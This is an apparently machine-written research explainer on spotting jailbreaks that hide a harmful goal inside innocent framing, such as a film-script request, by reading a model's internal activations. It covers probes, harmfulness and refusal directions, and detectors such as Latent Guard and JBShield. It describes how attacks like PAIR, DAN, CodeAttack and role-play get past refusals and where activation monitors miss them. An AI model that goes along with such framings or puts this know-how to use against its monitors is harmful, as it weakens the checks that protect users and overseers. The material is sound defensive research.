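# Detecting jailbreaks that hide a harmful goal in innocent framing, from a language model's internal activations

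## What is a concealed jailbreak, and what can be read from a model's activations?

Large language models are programs that continue text. The companies that release them as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as one for a guide to cheating in an online exam. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks keep the forbidden request and change only how it is presented, for example by asking for the exam guide as a scene in a film script, a research exercise or a favour for a worried friend.

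In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt by its goal and its framing. The goal is what the prompt asks the model to deliver, however the writer words it. The framing is how the prompt presents that goal, including the story, the role it assigns, the justification and the tone. A concealed jailbreak is a fluent jailbreak that keeps a harmful goal and hides it through framing. Farzam and colleagues call this a "goal-preserving framing" attack. Because the text of such a prompt looks ordinary, they and other researchers look for signs of the attack in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the prompt.

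### Jailbreaks with and without visible traces

Some jailbreaks look unusual. GCG, a well-known automated attack, appends to a harmful request a string of characters chosen by an optimisation procedure, and the string usually reads as gibberish. It can be detected with a simple statistic called perplexity, which measures how poorly a reference language model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens (the word pieces into which a model splits text), and it is higher for random characters than for fluent prose. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study of jailbreaks collected from real chat logs, reports an average perplexity of about 4,063 for successful GCG prompts against the open model Vicuna-7B, compared with about 9 for PAIR, an attack that produces fluent prose.

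A filter with a threshold at 1,000 would therefore catch most GCG strings and miss PAIR entirely. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent, publicly circulating jailbreaks, and it flagged none. A lower threshold would flag more harmless text, because code, web addresses and mathematics also have high perplexity (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

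GCG prompts and fluent jailbreaks also differ in a way that matters for defences that edit the prompt before checking it. Deleting the gibberish from a GCG prompt leaves a plain harmful request, which an ordinary safety filter can recognise. The harmful content of a fluent jailbreak is the meaning of the whole text, and Pratap and colleagues define theirs partly as having no short passage whose removal would neutralise the prompt.

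### Four kinds of prompt

Goal and framing can vary separately, which gives four kinds of prompt. The examples below follow prompts that Farzam and colleagues print.

| | Plain framing | Elaborate framing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful goal** | A direct request for a guide to cheating in online exams | A request to help with a film script by describing how a character cheats in online exams |
| **Benign goal** | A direct request for advice on protecting one's own work from piracy | A request to help with a film script by describing how a character protects books and music from piracy |

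The top right cell holds the concealed jailbreaks. They are hard to detect because the harmless prompts in the bottom right cell have similar framing. In the original wording, both film-script prompts cast the model as "a consultant for a movie script" and end with nearly the same assurance that the text is for fictional purposes and "will not be used in real life". A detector that has learned to recognise the role and the disclaimer will flag both. Novelists, teachers and security researchers write prompts like the harmless one for ordinary reasons.

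*WildTeaming at Scale* tested what happens when training leaves out benign prompts that look like jailbreaks. Its dataset has about 262,000 examples covering all four kinds of prompt (harmful and benign, each in plain and elaborate form). When only the harmful examples were added to the training of a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), the model refused 54.4% of a test set of 250 benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks. When all four kinds were added, it refused 1.6%. Elaborate harmful prompts succeeded 0.2% of the time against the first model and 1.7% against the second, so the extra refusals added very little safety. These figures concern a model's own refusals, but a separate detector can learn the same shortcut. If every elaborate prompt in its training data is harmful, it can classify those prompts perfectly by their style, without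 detecting harm at all.

The prompts are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Farzam and colleagues label as benign the goal of describing how cults have indoctrinated people. In the elaborate version of that prompt, a novelist wants a chapter with "step-by-step strategies" and "psychological manipulation techniques". The story has arguably changed the request itself as well as its framing.

### From a prompt to a vector

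A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account, in which each layer adds to each token's vector twice. First, attention adds information from that token and the tokens before it. Then a small neural network processes the updated vector separately from the others and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into probabilities for the next token.

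The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. A 40-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,280 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long, so the designer of a detector has to choose which ones to use. Many use those at the end of the prompt, because a token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the final tokens' activations can reflect the whole request. Arditi and colleagues use the formatting tokens that a chat program inserts after the user's text. Others use every activation. The detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reads all layers at every token and updates a harm score as the text is processed.

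Single numbers in an activation rarely mean much to a human reader. A direction, a fixed vector in the same space along which some property of the prompt varies, is often more informative. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations in each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

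*r* = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Arditi and colleagues computed *r* from 128 training prompts of each kind. The direction of *r* shows how the two averages differ, and its length shows by how much. Researchers often divide *r* by its length to keep only its direction, as *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) does with 450 prompts of each kind.

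Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with harmful prompts averaging (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, −1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's score is the sum of its activation's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3. A new prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 2.0, slightly on the harmless side.

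The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are also longer or blunter, the direction will partly reflect length and bluntness. Refusal causes the same problem. If a model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, plain requests provide no way to distinguish a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the request is harmful, from a refusal direction, which tracks whether the model is about to refuse. A successful concealed jailbreak makes it possible to distinguish them, because the request is harmful but the model complies.

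### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. The linear probe is the most common kind. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) it has the form

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation, *w* a vector of learned weights and *b* a learned constant. The probe flags the input when *z* is positive. Geometrically, it cuts the activation space in two with a flat boundary. A difference-of-means direction can serve as *w*, but training usually chooses *w* and *b* to reduce errors on labelled examples, which lets the probe discount dimensions that are merely noisy. Some designs transform *h* first, so that the boundary can curve. Others convert *z* into a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, as in the probes that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes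 for catching harmful content while a model is still writing its answer.

Probes began as a diagnostic tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces them to 2016 work on what information a linear classifier could recover from a frozen network, and describes their more recent use as safety monitors. Much of their appeal is that they need little extra compute. The model already computes its activations to answer, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts the compute for a probe at roughly a millionth of what a separate language model would need to monitor the same input.

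A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information that separates the training labels, and that a weighted sum can extract it. That information may not affect whether the model answers, and it may be about something that merely accompanies harm in the examples.

### How to score a detector

Four measures recur in this research. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent prompts that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks) and recall (the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen jailbreak higher than a randomly chosen innocent prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

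These metrics can give very different impressions of one detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are jailbreaks, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 90 innocent prompts. Its accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a detector would reach by never flagging anything. Its recall is 80%, its precision 47% and its F1 about 0.59. Its false-positive rate is 10%, and on a service where nearly all prompts are innocent, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real jailbreaks. AUROC can't be calculated from these counts because it depends on the detector's scores and not on any one threshold. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the strict threshold that a deployed system needs.

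### A decision model from framing theory

Farzam and colleagues use framing theory to explain why a change of framing can alter a model's answer when the goal stays the same. Framing theory, a body of work in psychology and political science that Dennis Chong and James Druckman reviewed in 2007, distinguishes what a message states from how it is presented.

In the classic demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people saved, 72% of 152 respondents chose it, compared with 22% of another 155 when it was described as 400 people dead. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found a similar effect with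 medical treatments. Surgery was more attractive relative to radiation therapy when the figures gave the probability of living rather than dying.

Those experiments hold the facts constant and change only the wording. A jailbreak's framing usually adds new material, such as a film or an employer, so it is closer to what framing theorists call an emphasis frame. An emphasis frame draws attention to some considerations over others, which changes how much each one weighs in the decision.

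Farzam and colleagues turn this into a formula. They treat the language model as an agent that either complies or refuses. The task behind a goal has merits *r* and penalties *b*, each a list with one number per consideration, and the framing supplies a list of weights *ω*. The model complies when

*ω* · (*r* − *b*) > *U*

where *U* is a threshold that the model acquired in training. A bare request has a "null framing", in which every weight is 1.

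For example, suppose there are two considerations, helpfulness to the user and breach of the rules, and *r* − *b* is (4, −6) for the exam guide, with a threshold of 0. With weights of (1, 1), the total is 4 − 6 = −2, and the model refuses. If the film script halves the weight on the breach, the weights become (1, 0.5). The total is then 4 − 3 = +1, and the model complies, although the goal's merits and penalties have not changed. With the weight on helpfulness still at 1, the model complies whenever the weight on the breach is below two thirds.

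The formula is an analogy, and Farzam and colleagues do not measure its weights, merits, penalties or threshold in any language model. They use it to motivate a method that separates goal from framing inside the activations, so that a detector can use the framing alone. But the same arithmetic shows a difficulty with that plan. A prompt that puts the advice on piracy into the same film script might have merits and penalties of (4, 0), for a total of 4 under either set of weights. The model is right to comply with this prompt, but its framing is identical to the jailbreak's, so weights alone cannot separate the two.

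The formula also assumes that the model always registers the harmful goal, which only experiments can test. It ties each goal to one task with fixed merits and penalties, so a harmful goal always enters the sum at full strength and the framing can only discount it. A framing might instead work earlier, by keeping the model from recognizing that the film scene amounts to an exam guide. The penalty of −6 would then never enter the sum, and a detector looking for the harmful goal in the activations would find little.

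## Does the model still register the harmful goal when the framing hides it?

Researchers have reported evidence that models register the harmful goal behind a disguise, and also evidence that they don't. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which jailbreaks the researchers tested and where in the prompt they measured activations. If the goal leaves no trace in the prompt's activations, a detector has to look for the disguise or wait for the model's answer.

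### Early evidence that jailbreaks hide harm

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 25 types of jailbreak on four open chat models. They had ChatGPT rewrite harmful questions as harmless ones with mostly the same words, then subtracted the mean activation on the harmless questions from the mean on the harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction. In most of the models, activations at the end of the instruction had a much lower cosine similarity to this direction for successful jailbreaks than for plain harmful questions. Ball and colleagues concluded that effective jailbreaks reduce a model's perception of harm.

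The size of the drop did not predict how often a jailbreak succeeded. Some of the largest drops came from prompts that placed the harmful question among harmless writing tasks, such as poems. On Vicuna 13B, the poem version succeeded 33% of the time, while a persona prompt called AIM succeeded 97% of the time.

Ball and colleagues also took their harmfulness direction from activations at the tag that closes the user's turn, which is a problem because Arditi and colleagues had linked activations there to the decision to refuse. A successful jailbreak lowers refusal by definition, so a refusal direction mislabelled as harmfulness would have given the same result. Ball and colleagues knew of this risk and repeated the analysis with activations averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The drops remained but were smaller in three of the four models.

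### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which follows the chat formatting tokens. They chose these positions because models refuse harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

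Zhao and colleagues used the models' mistakes to find out what each position encodes. A chat model sometimes answers a plainly harmful request, and sometimes refuses a harmless one, as it might with a question about killing a computer process. The researchers first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to. A harmful request that the model answered should be closer to the refused harmful requests if the position encodes harmfulness, and closer to the answered harmless requests if it encodes refusal.

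*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined models' activations on two kinds of mistake, harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused. The activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last instruction token, but by whether the model refused at the last token of the prompt. In a post about the paper, the researchers add that they also tested neighbouring positions, and that only the last instruction token separated both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

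The same post raises an objection to this reading. The final token might also encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. The model would then answer a harmful request because its activations represented the request as harmless, and the clusters would look the same. Ruling this out requires changing the activations and observing what the model does.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from models' activations at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Meta's Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Steering harmless requests along either direction, which means adding it to the activations while the model runs, made models refuse, so refusals alone were not evidence that the directions do different things.

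The reply inversion test separates them by making "yes" the right answer for harmful requests. The researchers put the user's request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request inside the question | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
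|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (baking a cake) | No | Added: Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtracted: No | No |

Adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer on the harmful request to "No". If the direction encoded a judgement of harm, adding it should have pushed the model towards "Certainly". The cake example is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No".

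A reader of the post asked what "refusal" meant in this test. The researchers replied that the refusal rate they had plotted was the share of "No" answers, and that "refusal direction" was mainly a functional label for a direction that elicits words that mean refusal. But a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than declined it, so the refusal direction may track the vocabulary of refusing more than a decision to decline. This matters less for detecting harm, because the evidence for the harmfulness direction comes from the other column.

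*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a similar experiment on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On a classification task, the models wrote "I cannot assist" when the researchers subtracted a compliance direction, and "it is safe" when they subtracted a direction for perceived harm. The average cosine similarity between these directions was again about 0.1.

### Latent Guard

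Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals in jailbreak prompts. Overall the prompts scored low on refusal, but some kinds of jailbreak still scored high on harmfulness. Based on this result, they proposed a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its activation at the last instruction token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. The largest reported gap was on persuasion jailbreaks, which resemble the concealed jailbreaks considered here because they try to persuade the model to comply. On Qwen2, they report 75% accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness signal also changed little after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, so it may survive tampering that removes refusals.

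Latent Guard caught 75% of the prompts in the persuasion group, all of which were jailbreaks. The comparison included harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, but those were plain requests, and no group had harmless requests in persuasive framing. Latent Guard's reference clusters also came from plain requests, so it can't have learned persuasive style from them, but persuasive prompts might still fall on the harmful side for some reason other than harm. Other detectors rest on a similar premise, including JBShield, which is based on the claim that harm stays recognisable in jailbreaks.

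### Personas, rewording and code

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that some jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal more than others. They computed the two directions at the same positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from the chat dataset UltraChat. They then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak along both directions. The table gives their results for layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model.

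| Jailbreak | Disguise | Harmfulness at end of instruction | Refusal at end of prompt | Harmfulness during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Assigns the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | A second model rewords the request repeatedly | Negative | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Presents the request as a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The DAN result agrees with Zhao and colleagues. PAIR and CodeAttack are closer to the possibility that the framing keeps the harm from registering.

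Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewording makes requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions, which the model represents as more harmless than ordinary harmless prompts. A more mundane explanation is the choice of reference prompts. AdvBench and UltraChat differ in style as well as in harm, so the difference between their means will partly reflect style, and a long, polite request may score low because it does not read like AdvBench. PAIR's negative scores were strongest in the last few layers and in layers 0 to 4. In those early layers, the model has done little to combine words into meaning, so the effect there, at least, seems to reflect the wording more than the goal.

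The PAIR result is also less certain on the second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues report moderate to high values on both directions for PAIR prompts on Qwen in one passage, but negative harmfulness on both models in another. The CodeAttack result is clearer, since its prompts overlapped with harmless ones on Qwen as well.

### Why PAIR can succeed with refusal intact

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why PAIR prompts succeed even though the refusal direction is active. The paper tested seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models, using probes trained to separate harmful from safe prompts. On Llama-2-7B, the probes classified PAIR prompts as harmful in the final layers. They classified prompts from three other methods as safe in every layer: ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception, which places the request inside nested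 fictional stories.

He et al.'s probes may mostly measure refusal, which would explain why their PAIR result seems to contradict the finding that PAIR hides harm. They read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao et al. found refusal. They also translated their probes' directions into words, using the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into next-token scores. Two of the three probe designs gave "Sure" and "certain" at the safe end and "cannot" at the harmful end. If these probes do mostly measure refusal, their PAIR result matches that of Chua et al., who found that the refusal signal also stayed active in Llama-3.1-8B.

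He and colleagues then examined the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step. They scored each head by how much its output favoured a refusal word such as "Sorry" over an affirmative word such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and another in layer 26 contributed most to affirmation. They scaled the scores so that the refusal head scored 1 on plain harmful prompts and the affirmation head scored 1 on safe prompts. DeepInception prompts lowered the refusal head's score to 0.10 and raised the affirmation head's score to 1.00. PAIR prompts left the refusal head's score at 1.00 but raised the affirmation head's score to 0.98.

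So a jailbreak may succeed by adding a strong push to comply, without removing the push to refuse. He et al. conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal components, but their figures for PAIR on this model do not fit that conclusion. They also report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the probe's safety score for a jailbreak and how far the jailbreak shifts these components. Some correlation is expected, because the words used to score the heads came from the probe's direction.

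### Harmful and harmless requests in the same story

Most of these experiments compare jailbreaks with plain prompts, so a change in the signal could come from the extra text around the request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) controlled for this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and putting both into the same role-play text. The four role-play settings included a military intelligence briefing and an academic threat analysis. Role-play reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 41–99%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 10% or less, averaged over the four settings.

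Let *r* be the average difference between harmful and harmless activations for plain requests, and *δ* the same difference inside the role-play. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the original difference survives:

*ρ* = (*δ* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means it has vanished along that direction. If *r* is (3, 4) and the role-play shrinks the difference to (2.4, 3.2), *ρ* is 20/25, or 0.8. If only (0.3, 0.4) remains, *ρ* is 0.1.

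When the role-play overturned a refusal, the measured *ρ* in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the formatting tokens that introduce the answer. When the model still refused, the value at the start of the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The harmful and harmless requests therefore remained distinct where the user stated them, but the distinction had mostly faded by the start of the answer.

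When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part of the difference back to the activations at the start of the answer, the model refused every harmful request in some settings. They treat this test as exploratory because they used the same requests to build the edit and to evaluate it. On held-out requests, a related edit that removed the average effect of the scenario text also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Google's Gemma. Activations at this point evidently influence refusal, but editing them did not selectively block harmful requests.

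The high values over the request are not very surprising, because the role-play left the request's wording unchanged. A token's activations cannot depend on later tokens, so rules and output instructions placed after the request could not have altered them. The result applies to framings that state the goal in plain words, and is weak evidence about prompts that reword it. The scores also describe averages over groups of prompts, so they do not show how often a detector would classify individual prompts correctly.

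Detection is also harder in deployment because the tokens that make up the request aren't labeled. Latent Guard uses the activation at the last token of the user's text. If a role-play prompt ends with a list of rules, that token belongs to the rules. Its activation can still carry information about the request, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure it there.

### Reading the answer instead of the prompt

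If a disguise removes the harm signal from the prompt, the signal may return once the model starts writing harmful text. Chua and colleagues tested this by computing a second pair of directions from answers. They obtained harmful answers by removing the refusal direction from the model while it was writing. They then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages gave a harmfulness direction, and the difference between the refusal and harmful averages gave a refusal direction.

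On both Llama and Qwen, the model's activations while answering DAN and PAIR prompts resembled those for ordinary harmful answers. Activations for CodeAttack answers moved away from the harmless group but reached only a region of moderate activation. Chua and colleagues later contradict this CodeAttack result by saying that the model treats both the prompt and the answer as fully benign. Their plots also show each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaks, which a real-time detector would not know in advance.

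Chua and colleagues examined the harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. The two directions were distinct in the answers of all five, but in the prompt they overlapped more in Mistral and Qwen than in Llama and Gemma.

A monitor that reads activations during the answer can act only after the model has begun to produce the harmful content, so the system must hold back or interrupt the text. An ordinary output filter could also check that text, which removes part of the reason for using activations. The monitor can also check too early. He et al. show an example of AutoDAN, another jailbreak method, in which Llama-2-7B begins with a refusal and then complies, so a monitor that checked only the first few words would record a refusal.

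Chua and colleagues also used their findings to build a defence, HARC, which fine-tunes a model so that activity along either direction also produces activity along the other. They scored answers with a judge model, rescaling its ratings to run from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score for PAIR fell from 0.47 to 0.06, but for CodeAttack it fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. They attribute the difference to CodeAttack leaving little harm signal for the training to amplify. Linking the directions only in the prompt or only in the answer gave nearly the same average on Llama (0.120 and 0.113), so these results do not show which position matters more.

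### Changes from layer to layer

Hoffend (2025), in *Jailbreaks Peak Early, Then Drop*, compared activations at all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B in 300 tests. Each test used a base prompt, a variant and a close paraphrase of the base. The score at each layer was the distance between the activations of the base and the variant, minus the distance between those of the base and its paraphrase. For ordinary harmful requests, the score rose until about layer 75 and then fell by 6% to 13%. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

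This could mean that the model detects a jailbreak midway and then overrides that detection. Hoffend warns that the unusual structure of jailbreak prompts might produce the same curve, and that the experiment had no harmless prompts with jailbreak-like formatting to rule this out. A more basic problem is that the distance between the two prompts in the printed example measures the added framing rather than harm, because both have the same goal. The base prompt is a question about how to break into a car, and the variant is the same question preceded by a fake system instruction.

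The other studies give better guidance on which layers to probe, but no rule that holds across models. Chua et al. found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and most distinct from about layer 20 to 28, so a probe at layer 12 could easily confuse them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the similarity did not peak in the middle layers. He et al. found that most jailbreaks look safe in roughly the first 10 layers of their models. But in Llama-2-7B, their probes only approached 99% accuracy on plain prompts after about layer 10, so the early readings are hard to interpret.

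### Which disguises leave the goal visible

Whether the model still registers the harmful goal depends mostly on how the framing changes the wording of the request. Personas and role-play usually leave the goal in plain language, and there is good evidence that the harm signal survives in those cases. The film-script request, for example, still asks how a character cheats in online exams. Latent Guard's results on Qwen2 suggest that the signal often survives persuasion jailbreaks too. The evidence is mixed for requests that another model has thoroughly reworded, and it may partly reflect the style of the reference prompts. When requests were disguised as code, Chua and colleagues found little or no harm signal in the prompt on the two models they checked.

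A probe can best read the harmful goal at the tokens of the request itself or at the end of the user's instruction, in layers where that model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Activations at the last token of the prompt mainly indicate whether the model is about to refuse, and many successful jailbreaks suppress that signal. A probe trained at that token on plain harmful and harmless prompts can reach nearly perfect accuracy and still classify a DeepInception prompt as safe. When a disguise removes the goal from the prompt's activations, a detector that must act before the answer begins can only look for the disguise itself.

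## Can a jailbreak be recognised by the concepts it activates?

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of the same name that flags a prompt only when its activations show both a harmful goal and a disguise. Farzam and colleagues call JBShield the closest counterpart to their own detector, which separates goal from framing.

Zhang and colleagues define each signal as the difference between a model's activations on two sets of prompts. The "toxic concept" compares harmful or jailbreak prompts with benign ones, and the "jailbreak concept" compares jailbreaks with plain harmful prompts. They argue that a model detects the harm in both plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks, but complies with a jailbreak because the jailbreak concept overrides the toxic one. Chua and colleagues' results on code disguises suggest that a disguise can remove the harm signal.

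The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode high-level concepts as directions, or small sets of directions, in their activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that researchers often build methods on this hypothesis without trying non-linear alternatives.

### Extracting a concept

To extract the toxic concept at one layer, Zhang and colleagues take *N* harmful and *N* benign prompts and pair them at random. They represent each prompt by its activation at the last token. Subtracting the benign activation from the harmful one in each pair gives *N* difference vectors, which form the rows of a matrix *D*. They then compute the first singular vector of *D*. This is the vector *v* of length 1 that maximises

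(*d*₁ · *v*)² + (*d*₂ · *v*)² + … + (*d*ₙ · *v*)²

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the rows. It is the single direction that best accounts for the differences. If two pairs gave differences of (3, 1) and (1, 3), *v* would be about (0.71, 0.71), which is also the direction of their average. The jailbreak concept comes from the same procedure with jailbreak and harmful prompts.

To interpret a direction, the researchers list the words that score highest along it, using the same method as He and colleagues.

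### From two concepts to a decision

JBShield uses one layer for each concept. To choose the layer for the toxic concept, Zhang and colleagues compute the average cosine similarity between paired harmful and benign activations at every layer. They pick the layer with the lowest average, where the two kinds of prompt differ most, and call it the critical layer. They choose the layer for the jailbreak concept in the same way, using jailbreak and harmful prompts.

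At these layers they extract a toxic direction *t* and a jailbreak direction *j*. The toxic direction comes only from plain harmful and benign prompts. A new prompt with activation *a* at the relevant layer then gets two scores:

*s*ₜ = cosine similarity between (*a* − average benign activation) and *t*

*s*ⱼ = cosine similarity between (*a* − average harmful activation) and *j*

For each score, Zhang and colleagues use the threshold with the highest Youden's J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) on the calibration prompts. Suppose five harmful prompts have toxic scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and five benign ones have 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 catches four of the harmful prompts and flags no benign ones, so J is 0.8. A threshold of 0.3 catches all five but also flags two benign prompts, which lowers J to 0.6, so they would use 0.5.

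JBShield flags a prompt when both scores reach their thresholds. The table applies this rule to the four kinds of prompt, with invented scores and a jailbreak threshold of 0.4.

| Prompt | Toxic score | Jailbreak score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a guide to cheating in online exams | 0.7 | 0.1 | No |
| Film script about a character who cheats in online exams | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
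| Direct request for advice on preventing piracy | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Film script about a character who prevents piracy | 0.2 | 0.7 | No |

The direct request for the exam guide passes because it isn't disguised, and the model should refuse it anyway. The direct request about piracy exceeds the jailbreak threshold, which can happen because benign prompts aren't used to set that threshold. The toxic score therefore has to prevent false alarms for ordinary users.

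The framing can change the toxic score even when the harm stays the same, because cosine similarity depends on the whole difference vector. Suppose *t* is (1, 0) and a plain harmful request differs from the benign average by (3, 0), which gives a cosine of 1. If wrapping the request in a story adds (0, 4), the difference becomes (3, 4) and the cosine falls to 0.6, even though the component along *t* is still 3. A framing that adds a vector along *t* would raise the score of a harmless prompt.

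### Results on nine attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models and nine attacks. They took 850 benign prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, and 850 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. They also used 32,600 jailbreak prompts, with 850 for each attack on each model except for DrAttack (520) and Puzzler (50). They calibrated the detector separately for each attack, with 30 benign, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts, and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy was 0.95 and average F1 was 0.94.

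| Attack | Method | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewords the request | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| In-the-wild | People write and share the prompts | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request and reassembles it | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Puzzler | Replaces the request with clues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
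| AutoDAN | Optimises a role-play template | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| GCG | Adds an optimised suffix | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| SAA | Combines a template and a suffix | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Zulu | Translates the request into Zulu | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Base64 | Encodes the request | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The averages are lowest for PAIR (0.87) and in-the-wild prompts (0.88), the attacks most like the concealed jailbreaks considered here. Farzam and colleagues name PAIR as a well-known example of such jailbreaks. Attacks that share an obvious feature, such as a language, an encoding or a template, average about 0.98. Thirty examples are probably enough to learn such a feature, but PAIR words each request differently. JBShield's accuracy was only 0.59 to 0.75 on GoalFrameBench, a dataset in which Farzam and colleagues varied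 goals and framings separately.

Another experiment used 100 in-the-wild prompts that had succeeded against all five models, with 30 for calibration and 70 for testing. Accuracy ranged from 0.79 on Vicuna-13B to 0.88 on Mistral-7B. The Vicuna-13B result is well below the 0.99 in the main test. One possible reason is that many prompts in the main dataset fail, and a model that is about to refuse a prompt already shows a signal that a detector can use. Without a defence, only 26% of a sample of 50 in-the-wild prompts succeeded against Llama-2-7B.

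The main test also leaves the role of the jailbreak concept unclear. It contained equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts but no plain harmful ones, so much of the reported accuracy might have come from the toxic score alone.

### Problems with the accuracy figures

Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.62 for Llama Guard, but "accuracy" here seems to mean the share of jailbreaks caught. On a test with equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts, a detector that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.5 in the usual sense, yet several other detectors in the comparison have an accuracy and F1 of 0.00. Llama Guard's figures also fit this definition if it raised almost no false alarms, and its accuracy in the usual sense would then be about 0.81. The F1 scores (0.94 for JBShield and 0.75 for Llama Guard) are a fairer comparison.

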